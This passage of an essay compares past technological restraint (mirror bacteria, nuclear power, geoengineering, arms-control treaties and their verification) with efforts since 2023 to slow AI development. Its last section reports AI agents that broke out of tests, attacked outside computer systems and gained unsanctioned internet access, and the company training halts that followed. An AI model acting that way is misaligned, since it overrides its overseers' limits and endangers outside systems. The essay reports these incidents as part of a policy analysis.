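The most recent case involves a technology that does not exist yet. Proteins and DNA have a handedness, like gloves, and all known life uses the same version of each. A mirror bacterium would be built from the opposite versions. Immune systems might fail to recognise it, and the viruses and predators that keep ordinary bacteria in check might be unable to attack it, so it could spread through people, animals and crops. In December 2024, 38 scientists, some of whom had worked towards mirror cells, warned of this in the journal *Science* and said that nobody should create mirror bacteria without compelling evidence that they would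 be safe.

The scientists thought a mirror bacterium was at least a decade away, and only a few well-equipped groups are likely to be able to make one. Those groups would not give up much by holding back, since chemists can make useful mirror-image molecules, for example for drugs, without creating anything alive. The call is evidence that scientists can spot a danger early and speak up, but nobody has yet had the chance to ignore it, and it will be years before anyone knows whether scientists can keep to it.

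### Nuclear power and geoengineering

American electricity companies gave up a more valuable technology when they largely stopped building nuclear reactors. They had working designs and a huge market, and their costs fell as they built more until about 1970, then rose. Heninger reports in AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023) that reactors begun in the late 1970s took 2.4 times as long to build as those begun in the 1960s and cost nine times as much. Local protesters had stopped a plant at Bodega Bay, near San Francisco, in the early 1960s, and their successors built national organisations. They never won a national ban, even after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, but regulators kept tightening the safety rules, sometimes while a plant was half built. Apart from two reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia, begun in 2013, no reactor begun since 1978 has gone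 into service.

Heninger estimates that under better regulation, switching a fifth of American electricity from coal to nuclear would save about $16 billion a year, compared with total electricity sales of about $400 billion. It would also prevent about 20,000 early deaths a year from air pollution. By 2022, coal supplied only about a fifth of American electricity, so the switch would replace all coal power. Replacing natural gas instead would save about 2,000 lives a year and hardly any money.

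Heninger does not know how much of this was deliberate. Activists may have meant to price nuclear power out of the market, or regulators may simply have had no incentive to get plants built. Reactors are also an inherently difficult technology. *What Would You Do?*, an essay on nuclear regulation, notes that a nuclear plant employs about 20 times as many people as a gas plant of the same size.

France gets about 70% of its electricity from nuclear power, while Italy closed its last reactors by 1990. The American stall has lasted more than forty years but may be ending, partly because of AI. In 2024, Microsoft agreed to buy the power from a reactor at Three Mile Island that its owner plans to restart, and in 2025 the White House set a goal of quadrupling the country's nuclear capacity by 2050.

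Solar geoengineering would cool the planet by putting reflective particles into the upper atmosphere. Heninger (AI Impacts, 2023) estimates that it would directly cost $1–10 billion a year and bring worldwide benefits of $1–10 trillion a year by mid-century. A large country could pay for it alone and might make a net gain of about $10 billion a year, but no country has tried. Governments are reluctant to act without outdoor experiments to measure the risks, and opponents resist those experiments partly because nobody has shown that the experiments are safe.

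Climate scientists used to avoid writing about solar geoengineering. Paul Crutzen, a Nobel prize-winning chemist, broke that taboo in 2006, and the number of papers rose from one or two a year to more than 50 by 2009. Experiments remained difficult to carry out, and a British team cancelled a test called SPICE in 2012. Harvard researchers working on a project called SCoPEx planned a balloon flight over northern Sweden to test equipment without releasing any particles. They put it on hold in 2021 after objections from Swedish environmental groups and the Saami Council, which represents indigenous people in the region. They ended the project in 2024.

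A few groups have broken with the general restraint on solar geoengineering, at first on a very small scale. In 2022 the American start-up Make Sunsets launched balloons in Mexico, each carrying less than ten grams of sulphur, and the Mexican government then announced a ban. In 2025 a British government agency committed about £57 million to research that may include small outdoor experiments, and Stardust, a company that hopes to sell the technology to governments, raised $60 million.

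### Which of the causes would apply to AI?

Fear of harm was the main reason scientists held back from recombinant DNA and mirror life research. The people who understood the danger were also the ones who would have done the experiments, and they were few enough to reach with a letter. Many AI researchers are afraid too, but Korzekwa notes that AI already has a large body of research and many people who have built careers on it. He doubts that a taboo like the one that held back geoengineering papers would work so late in a field's development.

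Accidents can make the public fear a technology. Fukushima caused one confirmed death from radiation, but it led Germany to close all its reactors. According to research cited by AI Impacts, shutting half of them added about $3.4 billion a year in operating costs and climate damage and caused about 1,100 extra deaths a year from air pollution. This is some evidence against Tan's prediction that warning shots would not stop an AI race, although German power companies were not competing for a prize that only one could win.

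Moral aversion has kept people from cloning humans and, mostly, from editing embryos. It works without a treaty and can deter even someone who thinks the risk is small, because a scientist who cloned a baby would lose the respect of almost everyone in the field. Korzekwa thinks the world would be much safer if people saw building AI in defiance of regulations as similarly villainous. Today, building more capable AI brings researchers money and prestige.

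High costs held back nuclear power, and because companies built fewer reactors, they learned less about building them cheaply, which kept costs high. Korzekwa is very uncertain whether limits on the use of AI would slow its development in the same way, since a company might be able to make dangerous systems without selling many of them. Rules on AI would also be harder to enforce, because the construction of a nuclear plant is soon obvious, while a data centre training an AI can look much like one updating a search engine.

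Weak demand helps explain why nobody has cloned a person or built Teller's bomb, but it is the cause least likely to slow AI, which earns money at every stage of development. Maas observes that states and companies have found it easier to give up a technology on their own when it takes a long time to develop, has an uncertain payoff and earns nothing until it is finished.

Companies and governments do give up particular AI systems, but usually only after deploying them. *To Build or Not to Build?* (2026) identified 91 such cases from 2016 to 2025 in a database of AI incidents. In 77 of them, the organisation dropped the system after deployment, and in 23 it had reported problems with the system's performance. The paper also reports a survey of 28 people who work on AI. They described 12 systems that their organisations had abandoned and five that went ahead although the respondent thought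 they should not have. Withdrawing a system after release would not work for an AI that its makers could no longer switch off.

The biggest difference between nuclear power and AI may be how many failures of restraint the world can tolerate. Two nuclear plants are roughly twice as risky as one, so a country that prevents nine plants out of ten has prevented most of the danger. Korzekwa warns that if a single AI system could threaten everyone, restraint as successful as that on nuclear power would not be enough. Mirror life poses the same problem, because a single escape could threaten everyone.

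### Did protest make the difference?

Protesters opposed several of these technologies, but it is hard to tell how much they changed. In an informal study, a researcher who had taken part in AI protests estimated their effect by judging how likely each outcome was with the protests and how likely it would have been without them. By these estimates, protests raised the probability of SCoPEx's cancellation by 30–60 percentage points, of Europe's freeze on new genetically modified crops in the late 1990s by 30–50, and of Germany's exit from nuclear power by 10–30.

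The German and European campaigns beat strong commercial interests. A 2010 law to extend the lives of German reactors would have earned their owners about €73 billion in extra profit. Opponents of genetically modified crops turned European opinion within about three years, even though no accident with the crops had hurt people.

The estimates are rough, however. They rest on two to four hours of research per case, and cause and effect is difficult to show, as the study acknowledges. For example, campaigners published an open letter against the SPICE test only after the team had postponed it, and the lead scientist blamed the cancellation on a conflict of interest over a patent. The study also chose cases in which protest might have mattered, so it cannot be used to estimate how often protests fail. French campaigners against nuclear power achieved much less than German ones. The French government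 had announced its nuclear programme without a public or parliamentary debate.

### Why the cases do not give a success rate

Nobody has counted how often people have had the chance to give up a valuable but dangerous technology, so we can't work out how often they do. If all 160 of Maas's candidates were real successes, the success rate would be 50% if there had been 320 opportunities and 1% if there had been 16,000.

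The number of successes is uncertain too. The list probably omits some, because people remember the weapons that states built and forget the ones they decided against. Maas adds that when historians find an abandoned project, they may wrongly assume it would never have worked. His later essay *No True Scotland* borrows an example from the historian Benjamin Breen, about wooden towers that the Kushan people built near modern Peshawar in the second century. The towers were at least 400 feet tall, but lightning repeatedly burned them down. Little trace of them remains, and a plan that somebody dropped after one meeting would leave even less evidence.

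Other cases do not belong on the list of successes. Maas attributes the decline of early electric cars in America to a belief that petrol cars were more masculine, but the electric cars of the time also had a short range. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that mould killed bacteria, and Grace points out that nobody made a serious effort to turn this into a drug until 1939. She reasonably takes such delays as evidence that economic forces are weaker than people think. But nobody was holding back penicillin on purpose, so the delay is weak evidence about whether a civilization could hold back AI.

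Many of the abandoned technologies were also worth little to the people who abandoned them. The United States once planned to secure its radio communications by putting half a billion copper needles into orbit, but communications satellites soon made the plan unnecessary. Such technologies are easy to give up, so a long list of them makes restraint look more common than it is when the stakes are high.

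The result also depends on whose choices we count. Maas reports that states undertook or considered between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programmes and abandoned most of them. Those abandoned programmes could count as twenty or more successes for individual states, but humanity as a whole has one failure, because nine states have nuclear weapons today. The count for humanity is the relevant one for an AI pause, since a pause needs every capable actor to stop.

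A long AI pause would require everyone who could build the technology to give up something they badly wanted, and to do so for decades. None of the cases above clearly meets that standard. Everyone observed the recombinant-DNA moratorium, but it was over within a year. The restraint on cloning has lasted nearly thirty years, but demand for it has been low. America's nuclear stall was long and expensive, but other countries kept building. Geoengineering comes closest, because no country has deployed it in the fifty years since scientists proposed it. But the incentive to deploy it has been weak so far, since a gain of $10 billion a year is small for a large country and the worst costs of climate change are still to come.

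### Do valuable technologies spread anyway?

Sceptics think this pattern is no accident. Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, argues in *The Coming Wave* (2023) that for technologies with many uses, "proliferation is the default". The Ottoman Empire did without a printing press until 1727, and Tokugawa Japan and imperial China shut out foreign inventions, but all three eventually gave in. Suleyman accepts nuclear weapons as a possible exception, but notes that they are unusually hard to build and that the world has still come close to nuclear war.

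Mechanize, a company that wants to automate all work, takes a stronger position in a post that Drago's *Technocalvinism* argues against. According to Mechanize, societies could restrict nuclear power because coal and gas do the same job. It considers nuclear weapons a better test because nothing else could replace them, and many countries built them despite efforts to stop their spread. It expects the same to happen with AI.

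Drago objects that nobody can test this theory if the only sign that a technology was decisive is that somebody built it. One of his counterexamples is that the Aztecs put wheels on toys but never used them for transport, even though handcarts need no animals. The AI researcher Jan Kulveit, also replying to Mechanize, concedes that humanity is not very coordinated now, but says a more purposeful civilization could choose its own path through the possible technologies. If he is right, the human record is evidence about species that coordinate about as badly as humans do, and the share of civilizations that slow down depends on how many coordinate better.

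Suleyman and Maas disagree less than they seem to, because they have different lengths of time in mind. The Ottomans adopted the printing press more than 250 years after Gutenberg built his. That delay wasn't permanent, but it was longer than almost anyone has asked for in AI. A pause in AI development only has to last until the safety work is finished, so a long enough delay counts as a success here.

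Suleyman's examples also involve societies that faced foreigners who already had the technology. If a whole species paused AI, nobody would be ahead of it, but each power would still worry that another was about to break the agreement. The biologists who observed the 1974 moratorium did not have to worry that whoever resumed first would conquer them. Maas says that AI lacks many of the features that made past weapons bans possible, and that history offers no reliable plan to copy. He is probably right that people who remember only the famous failures are too pessimistic about restraint, but an average over his whole list would be too optimistic about AI. Although many of his cases are weapons that military rivals gave up, he notes that some abandoned technologies had seemed unworkable, too expensive or redundant. Treaties in which rivals agreed to limit weapons they wanted are a closer comparison.

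## How well have rivals kept agreements to limit weapons and other dangers?

When military rivals agree to limit their weapons, each gives up arms it wants against an opponent it fears, and either might gain by cheating. The boldest attempt came in 1946, when the United States, then the only country with atomic bombs, offered to give them up under a system of international control.

### The Baruch Plan

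A committee under the diplomat Dean Acheson and the public official David Lilienthal designed the original scheme with the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer and other experts. They doubted that inspectors alone could stop a government from making bombs in secret, so they wanted a United Nations authority to own the world's uranium, run every plant capable of making bomb material, and do the weapons research itself. It would spread its plants across several countries so that no country would have a large head start if the system collapsed.

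The financier Bernard Baruch made the plan harsher before presenting it to the UN in June 1946. He wanted swift punishment for violators, possibly including atomic attack, with no Soviet veto over it. His plan began with a survey of Soviet resources and let the Americans keep their bombs until the end. Five days later, the Soviet delegate Andrei Gromyko proposed the reverse order. Every state would destroy its bombs within three months and punish violations under its own laws. In December, ten countries voted for Baruch's plan, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which amounted to a veto. The Soviet Union first tested a bomb in August 1949.

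Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, studied the Baruch Plan for lessons about technologies such as AI and concluded that there were more than enough reasons for its failure. One was the order of its stages. Henry Wallace, the American commerce secretary, complained that the Soviet Union had only two cards, its scientific progress and its uranium reserves, and that the Americans wanted to see both before deciding whether to keep playing. Another was inspections, because any that satisfied the Americans would probably have looked to the Soviet government like a threat to its existence.

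The Soviet and American governments also didn't want an agreement badly enough. Stalin had committed to building a bomb, and many American officials thought their monopoly would last for years. General Leslie Groves, who had run the American bomb project, compared Soviet industry to an oxcart and American industry to an automobile. By mid-1946, both sides were negotiating mainly for propaganda.

Some people proposed force instead. According to a listener, the philosopher Bertrand Russell argued in one speech that the United States should attack the Soviet Union before the Soviets had an atomic bomb. But the United States had only 13 atomic bombs at the end of 1947 and little idea where to aim them, and its public was tired of war.

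Zaidi and Dafoe doubt that better diplomacy would have saved the plan. They think success would have required very different circumstances, such as equal military power on both sides or Stalin's death in 1945. They also warn against drawing too much from the outcome of a single case. More hopefully, they find that a frightening enough technology can turn a radical idea into official policy. The committee's report came only seven months after Hiroshima. But much of the support was shallow, and Baruch's own team would accept only a deal that required no substantial compromise from the United States.

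### What rivals did agree to

Later agreements required much less. The table compares the main ones, along with the Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer and involves no military rivalry.

| Agreement | What it limits | How members check compliance | How long it has lasted | Known violations | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | Spread of nuclear weapons beyond five states | Inspections of civilian nuclear sites | Since 1970 | Secret programmes in Iraq, Libya and North Korea | Still in force; North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 |
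| SALT I Interim Agreement | Launchers for long-range missiles | Satellites and other intelligence | 1972–77, then informally into the 1980s | Disputed cases only | Expired |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty | Defences against long-range missiles | Satellites and other intelligence | 1972–2002 | A Soviet radar in Siberia | The US withdrew |
| Biological Weapons Convention | All biological weapons | No inspection system | Since 1975 | A very large Soviet programme | Still in force |
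| Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty | Land-based missiles with ranges of 500–5,500 km | Inspections until 2001, satellites | 1988–2019 | A Russian cruise missile | The US withdrew |
| START I | Long-range warheads and launchers | Inspections, data exchanges, satellites | 1994–2009 | Minor disputes | Expired; New START replaced it in 2011 |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | All chemical weapons | Declarations and inspections | Since 1997 | Syria; Russia, according to Western governments | Still in force |
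| New START | 1,550 deployed long-range warheads and 700 deployed launchers a side | Inspections until 2020, data exchanges until 2023, satellites | 2011–2026 | Russia halted inspections and data exchanges, and may have slightly exceeded the warhead limit | Expired |
| Montreal Protocol | Chemicals that destroy ozone | National reports and air measurements | Since 1989 | Smuggling in the 1990s; illegal production in China in the 2010s | Still in force |

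The Non-Proliferation Treaty let the five states that had already tested nuclear weapons keep them, at least until they could negotiate disarmament. Other members promised never to build any, in return for help with nuclear power. India, Pakistan and Israel, which never joined the treaty, and North Korea, which left it, now have nuclear weapons too. That makes nine nuclear powers, far fewer than the 15 to 25 that President Kennedy feared the world might have by the 1970s. But a similar treaty on AI would not pause AI development, because the leading powers could continue it.

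The Biological Weapons Convention applied equally to all its members, but the Soviet Union, one of its main sponsors, violated it on a large scale. The United States had already ended its germ weapons programme in 1969. The Soviet Union signed the convention in 1972 and then expanded its programme, partly through a nominally civilian agency called Biopreparat. According to *Biological Weapons*, by the Federation of American Scientists, the programme employed at least 25,000 people at its peak. Leitenberg's *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (2014) puts the number of facilities at 40 to 50.

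In 1979, anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. American officials suspected the truth but could not prove it, and the convention provided no inspectors. Firm evidence came only in October 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed a Biopreparat institute, defected. FAS dates Biopreparat's founding to 1973, so the deception had lasted about 16 years. In the earlier model of repeated play, if cheating is detected after one year, cooperation holds only when governments value next year's payoff at 80% or more of this year's. If detection takes 16 years, that threshold rises to nearly 99%.

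Ken Alibek, another senior defector, recalled believing that the Americans were cheating too. If Soviet leaders had cheated for that reason, better information might have stopped them. But Leitenberg, who interviewed former Soviet officials and scientists, concluded that an American disinformation effort had not influenced the decision to violate the convention.

The Chemical Weapons Convention has a permanent body of inspectors. By 2023, its members had destroyed all the stockpiles they had declared, about 72,000 tonnes of poison. Syria joined in 2013 under threat of an American attack, but it hid part of its arsenal and used sarin again in 2017. Any member can demand a short-notice inspection of a suspicious site in another country, but none did so in the convention's first 25 years.

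American and Soviet leaders began with limits that satellites could check. SALT I capped missile launchers but not the warheads on each missile, so both sides fitted several warheads to a missile and had far more warheads a decade later. The INF Treaty went further, and by 1991 the two countries had destroyed almost 2,700 missiles under it. But SALT I shows that a limit on one measure of power can push rivals to expand another, even without cheating. An AI agreement that capped the size of data centres could have the same effect if developers found ways to do more with each chip.

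The New START treaty between the United States and Russia worked for years before it ended. The two sides made 18 inspection visits a year until covid stopped them in 2020, and the visits never resumed, according to *Nukes Without Limits*, by the Council on Foreign Relations. In 2023, Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation over American support for Ukraine but promised to respect the treaty's limits. *The Aftermath*, by the Federation of American Scientists, notes that the State Department found no large-scale Russian activity above those limits, although Russia may have exceeded the warhead limit by a small number during parts of 2024. The treaty's main limits therefore seem to have held for several years without inspections.

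Putin offered to keep observing New START's limits for another year, but Donald Trump never formally replied, and the treaty expired on 5 February 2026. Liang (2026) reports in *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty* that Russia then said it would stay within the limits as long as the United States did. The United States wants a treaty that also deals with China's arsenal. China has little reason to accept limits, since it has just over 600 warheads while the United States and Russia are believed to have more than 5,000 each, according to AP's *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026). This is the problem of the laggard again, since equal restraint would keep China behind. Trump, Xi and Putin promised a dialogue on nuclear risks when they met in Shenzhen in November 2026, but they set out no steps towards limits, according to the Arms Control Association's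 *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026).

The Montreal Protocol has had the best results. It has eliminated about 99% of the ozone-destroying chemicals it controls, including the CFCs once common in refrigerators and spray cans. But its members had much less reason to cheat. The US Environmental Protection Agency estimated at the time that the benefits to the United States of cutting CFCs, mainly from preventing skin cancer, would far exceed the costs even if no other country joined in. Chemical companies could also sell substitutes, richer countries helped poorer ones pay for the change, and members restricted trade with countries that stayed out.

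Some factories cheated anyway. They hid from inspectors, but monitoring stations detected their emissions in air samples. In 2018, scientists reported that emissions of CFC-11, a banned gas, had been rising since about 2012, and they later traced much of the increase to eastern China. Emissions fell quickly after this became public.

### Why arms control is rare

*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) begins with the puzzle of why rivals so rarely agree to limit weapons. Arming is expensive, so both sides should be better off keeping the same balance of power with fewer weapons. States hardly ever let inspectors go wherever they like, even though this could remove a rival's fear of secret cheating, the usual explanation for why agreements are rare.

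Their explanation is that inspectors learn more than whether a state is cheating. Someone who checks a military base for banned missiles also learns how to attack the base. Monitoring must therefore reveal enough to deter cheating, but not so much that the other side would rather use the information than keep the agreement. Sometimes no level of monitoring meets both conditions.

A simplified version of their model shows how this happens. Suppose a secret attempt to build a weapon costs 1 and has a 10% chance of success each year, and the weapon would be worth 100 to the cheat. If monitoring exposes the attempt or the finished weapon appears, the cheat loses the benefits of the agreement, worth 20. The average gain from a year of cheating is 10 − 1 = 9. If monitoring catches an unfinished attempt with probability *τ*, the average loss is 20 × (0.1 + 0.9*τ*), which exceeds the gain when *τ*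 is above about 39%. If the chance of success is 20% a year, the gain is 19 and the loss is 20 × (0.2 + 0.8*τ*), so *τ* has to be above about 94%.

If the inspecting side would also learn how to win a war from inspections that catch more than 60% of attempts, rivals could still limit the slower weapon but not the faster one. For the slower weapon, they could use inspections that catch between 39% and 60% of attempts.

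The dilemma does not arise in two cases. If satellites and spies alone can provide the required level of monitoring, neither side has to admit inspectors. If inspections reveal nothing except cheating, then in this theory a deal is always possible, however tempting the weapon. With perfect monitoring, a state that cheated would gain no more than if it had armed without a deal, because its rival would see the attempt and respond just as fast.

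Coe and Vaynman test the theory on three periods. Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors. The office that had hidden the weapons also protected Saddam Hussein, and the CIA had reportedly used inspection visits to coordinate with coup plotters. American officials took the obstruction as evidence that Iraq still had something to hide, and the United States invaded in 2003.

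Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships but not armies or aircraft. A battleship took years to build in an open dockyard, so the British navy saw no need to inspect foreign ones. But civilian aircraft factories could quickly switch to making bombers, so checking them would have required inspectors. Britain refused to admit any, partly because they would have discovered how few military supplies it had.

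Cold War talks on freezing missile numbers failed in 1964. SALT I later succeeded because satellites had improved enough to count missiles in their silos. The missiles that the INF Treaty banned were small and mobile, so satellites could not keep track of them. The United States first demanded inspections anywhere at any time, then realised it could not safely accept them itself. The final treaty gave inspectors more limited access. At one Soviet factory, they could use a sensor to check whether a departing missile was a banned type without revealing the technical details of other missiles.

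These three arms races account for about 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries, but the trade-off did not necessarily cause all of that spending. Each case had other obstacles to agreement, and a government that dislikes an agreement can always use spying as an excuse. Some of the evidence is harder to dismiss in this way. In 1951, a CIA report recommended limiting inspections to protect American secrets, even though it described inspections as the only way to be sure of Soviet compliance.

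### Politics before inspection

Other scholars think Coe and Vaynman's account begins too late in the process. Weisiger (2024), in *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*, points out that rivals must decide whether to negotiate at all before they can negotiate over inspections. Trachtenberg (2025), in *Why Arms Control Must Fail*, argues that meaningful arms control between the United States and its opponents is impossible because the United States wants to preserve the international order and its opponents want to overturn it. Violations may also go unpunished after they are detected. Washington is reluctant to act on them because it wants to protect the negotiating process, according to a 2026 paper from the National Institute for Public Policy, which also published Trachtenberg's essay.

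Governments may also sign treaties for reasons other than saving money. Cameron (2020) argues in *What History Can Teach* that the superpowers used arms control partly to contain challenges to their joint dominance. Maurer (2018) finds in *The Purposes of Arms Control* that policymakers often seek disarmament, stability and military advantage in the same agreement.

Trachtenberg's claim is too strong, since two hostile powers did destroy a whole class of missiles and then accepted more than a decade of inspections. But the end of New START supports the broader point that solving the inspection problem is not enough. The Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance* explains that inspectors could count the warheads on a missile while covers hid the sensitive details. Nobody had found a flaw in this method when Russia stopped allowing it. Putin's reason, according to the Star Tribune's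 *The last US-Russia nuclear pact expires*, was that Russia could not let Americans inspect its nuclear sites while Washington and its allies openly sought its defeat in Ukraine. Countries close to war may refuse inspections that cautious rivals would accept.

States signed the Biological Weapons Convention although satellites could not check compliance and nobody had agreed to inspections, which seems to fit Coe and Vaynman's theory poorly. The United States had little to lose, because it had already given up the weapons. The outcome fits the theory better, since the convention did not restrain the party that wanted them. In 2001, the United States rejected a draft inspection system, saying that it would fail to catch cheats and would put defence and commercial secrets at risk.

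### How AI compares

The agreements that rivals mostly kept had several things in common, and AI shares only some of them.

Few parties had to agree, since two governments made all the missile treaties and a small number of companies produced most of the world's CFCs. AI development is fairly concentrated too, for now, with a handful of companies, mostly American and Chinese, building the most capable systems. But Zaidi and Dafoe warn that AI is an easier field to enter than nuclear technology was in the 1940s, and that private firms are likely to keep advancing it whatever governments do.

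It also helped that the objects were large and slow to build. Satellite images can reveal a big data centre as easily as a missile silo, but not what its computers are doing. Coe and Vaynman expect warships to be easier to limit than equally powerful cyber weapons for the same reason. Inspectors would have to go inside the data centre, where they might find military projects, customers' data or the AI itself, which they could copy. The trade-off between verification and secrecy will be severe unless inspectors can check the chips without seeing anything else, as the INF sensor allowed them to do with missiles.

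Small violations of nuclear limits brought little advantage. A country with 1,550 deployed warheads gains almost nothing from another 20, because it can already destroy its enemy. Zaidi and Dafoe write that the strategic value of nuclear weapons levels off once a country can retaliate after any attack, while AI's value has no obvious plateau. One hidden AI project could overtake everyone who kept the agreement. This is probably the most serious difference, because it means an AI agreement needs closer monitoring.

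Restraint was easier when there were substitutes. Refrigerator makers could switch to other gases, and armies that gave up poison gas still had explosives. The closest equivalent for AI is specialised systems, which Grace proposes relying on, but they would probably suit hospitals better than armies.

In one respect, rivals may find it easier to agree on limits to AI than on limits to the bomb in 1946. Zaidi and Dafoe, writing in 2021, thought that today's great powers had less directly opposed interests than Truman's America and Stalin's Soviet Union, and knew more about each other. But people in 1946 had seen what an atomic bomb did to Hiroshima, while the worst dangers of AI are still mostly predictions.

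### Counting weapons and stopping research

Most of the nuclear treaties limited how many weapons each side had and left both sides free to design better ones. A pause in AI would limit what people discover and build next, so it is more like a ban on weapons research, which is much harder to check.

Coe and Vaynman compare two agreements with a country skilled in nuclear technology, one allowing it a hundred weapons and the other none. The ban needs closer monitoring, because a first secret bomb changes the balance of power far more than a hundred-and-first. An AI pause resembles the ban, because if everyone has stopped, the first to resume could gain a great deal.

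Research also leaves inspectors fewer things to count. The Biological Weapons Convention bans developing germ weapons but allows work with the same germs for defence and medicine, so whether work is allowed can depend on the scientist's purpose. About half the staff of Biopreparat, the Soviet germ weapons organisation, worked on cures and antidotes, according to the Federation of American Scientists. Knowledge also remains after weapons are destroyed. Iraq still had people who could restart its weapons programmes after it dismantled them, and AI researchers would likewise remember how to build AI during a pause.

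The committee behind the original version of the Baruch Plan understood this problem, so it wanted an international authority to do the dangerous research itself. Signore Galilei's *The failed plan to centralize the world's nukes* (2026), a blog post that draws lessons for AI, suggests that partial, targeted enforcement may be more feasible than such a monopoly. The Non-Proliferation Treaty supports this, since it slowed the spread of nuclear weapons without a world authority owning the uranium. But partial enforcement may be too weak for AI if one successful violation is enough to cause a disaster.

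Nuclear test bans suggest a possible compromise, which is to ban the tests that outsiders can detect rather than the theoretical work they cannot observe. Monitors can detect an underground nuclear explosion from thousands of kilometres away. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 has never entered into force, yet from 1999 to 2025 North Korea was the only country known to have set off a nuclear explosion. The taboo may be weakening, since the Arms Control Association reports that American officials accuse China of having resumed tests. An AI agreement could similarly ban very large training runs, the long computations that produce the most capable systems, while allowing smaller experiments.

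Nuclear powers have kept studying and modernising their weapons without test explosions, using computer simulations and data from old tests. A ban on large training runs would probably constrain AI researchers less than a test ban constrains weapons designers, because better methods let a small run achieve what once took a large one. A fixed limit on run size would therefore slow AI researchers less each year, and the parties would have to keep lowering it.

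## How has humanity done with AI so far?

Humanity is the only species we know of that has come close to building AI it might not be able to control. Its attempts to slow AI development began in 2023 and are still going on, so nobody knows how they will end.

In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from powerful technologies, published an open letter asking every AI laboratory for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. More than 30,000 people signed, but no leading laboratory paused. Elon Musk signed, and less than four months later announced his own AI company, xAI. In October 2025, the same institute organised a shorter statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it would be safe and the public strongly supported it. No government has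 adopted such a ban.

The failure of the 2023 letter may not have set safety research back much. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), by the head of the AI company Anthropic, argues that the models of 2023 could not act coherently in the world or deceive people to any great extent. Studying them to learn about the dangers of later models would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Amodei may be right about the technical work, but the letter also asked companies to use the six-month pause to agree on safety rules that outside experts could audit, and they could have done that without more capable models. Three years later, the industry still had no such rules.

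### What the employees asked for

People in the industry grew more worried in 2026 for two reasons. AI systems were doing a growing share of the work of building their successors. This could lead to recursive self-improvement, in which each generation of AI designs the next faster than people can follow. AI agents, which carry out long tasks on their own, had also broken out of tests and attacked outside computer systems that nobody had told them to attack. The attacks did little damage, but the agents' makers had not expected them.

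On 28 July, employees of the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that 1,386 of them have signed, including Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and a co-founder of Google DeepMind. The signatories warn that AI may soon improve faster than anyone can understand or control, and that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. Their one request is that the American government support international work on the technology and institutions needed to control how fast the most advanced AI develops.

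The signatories did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, says in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) that they don't want a pause, but want to be able to slow down later with a third party's support. Their statement sets no deadline or capability limit, and they do not say what their companies will do if the government refuses.

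John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, said he signed because the statement "helps establish common knowledge about the possible need for coordination mechanisms". A public list of names has some value in an assurance game because it lets every company see that its rivals are worried too, but it doesn't show whether those rivals will stop. Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote beside his signature that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally".

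### What the companies did alone

Two companies did stop some of their work for a while without waiting for the others.

| When (2026) | Company | What it held back | For how long | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August | OpenAI | Some training runs | Two weeks | Its models had broken into another company's systems |
| Disclosed in early September | Anthropic | Training of unreleased models | Several weeks | Two incidents reported in late July |
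| September to October | OpenAI | Training of its most capable models | Until a security overhaul | A research model had gained limited internet access |
| November to January | Anthropic | The first stage of training its next model | At least six weeks | Better security and alignment |

*Cybersecurity concerns prompt OpenAI to pause some AI training runs* (Deutscher, 2026) reported OpenAI's first halt. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) gives the length of that halt and describes Anthropic's halt, which began before the company disclosed it. OpenAI's second halt had ended by 24 October, according to *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (The Jakarta Post, 2026).

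The last delay is different because no particular incident caused it. Amodei said Anthropic wanted time to improve the model's security and "the quality of its alignment" (Landymore, 2026, *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*). Anthropic also said it would wait 14 days before using any new frontier model to improve later ones.

Other companies carried on during these halts, so none was a full pause, and each company that halted decided for itself when to start again. Nolan observes that OpenAI and Anthropic seemed to be competing to look the most careful while trying not to slow down so much that they lost customers. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told her that the halts were a good first step, but the industry needed predictable slowdowns that outsiders could verify, rather than "ad hoc decisions to slow down".

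Still, the halts do not fit the simplest version of the prisoner's dilemma. These companies apparently feared losing more by carrying on than by halting for a few weeks. We cannot infer from this what they would do if they would probably lose their lead by halting.

### Amodei's plan

In the same essay, on 12 September, Amodei called for the whole industry to slow down. He wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build the next generation. The agents' attacks had also convinced him that a more capable group of equally misaligned agents could do catastrophic damage, perhaps within six to twelve months. He thinks even an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger, because today's models misbehave in ways that researchers can learn from.

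Amodei's proposal, which he calls "pacing", is a slowdown rather than a pause, since he says it does not mean halting training. Its three steps need not happen strictly in order.

In the first step, each leading company would give independent evaluators almost the same access as employees. The evaluators would check whether the company keeps its safety commitments and examine how it trains its models as well as the finished products. Amodei compares them to the government supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. Anthropic committed to this step without waiting for its rivals, and by the end of November it had begun working with such evaluators.

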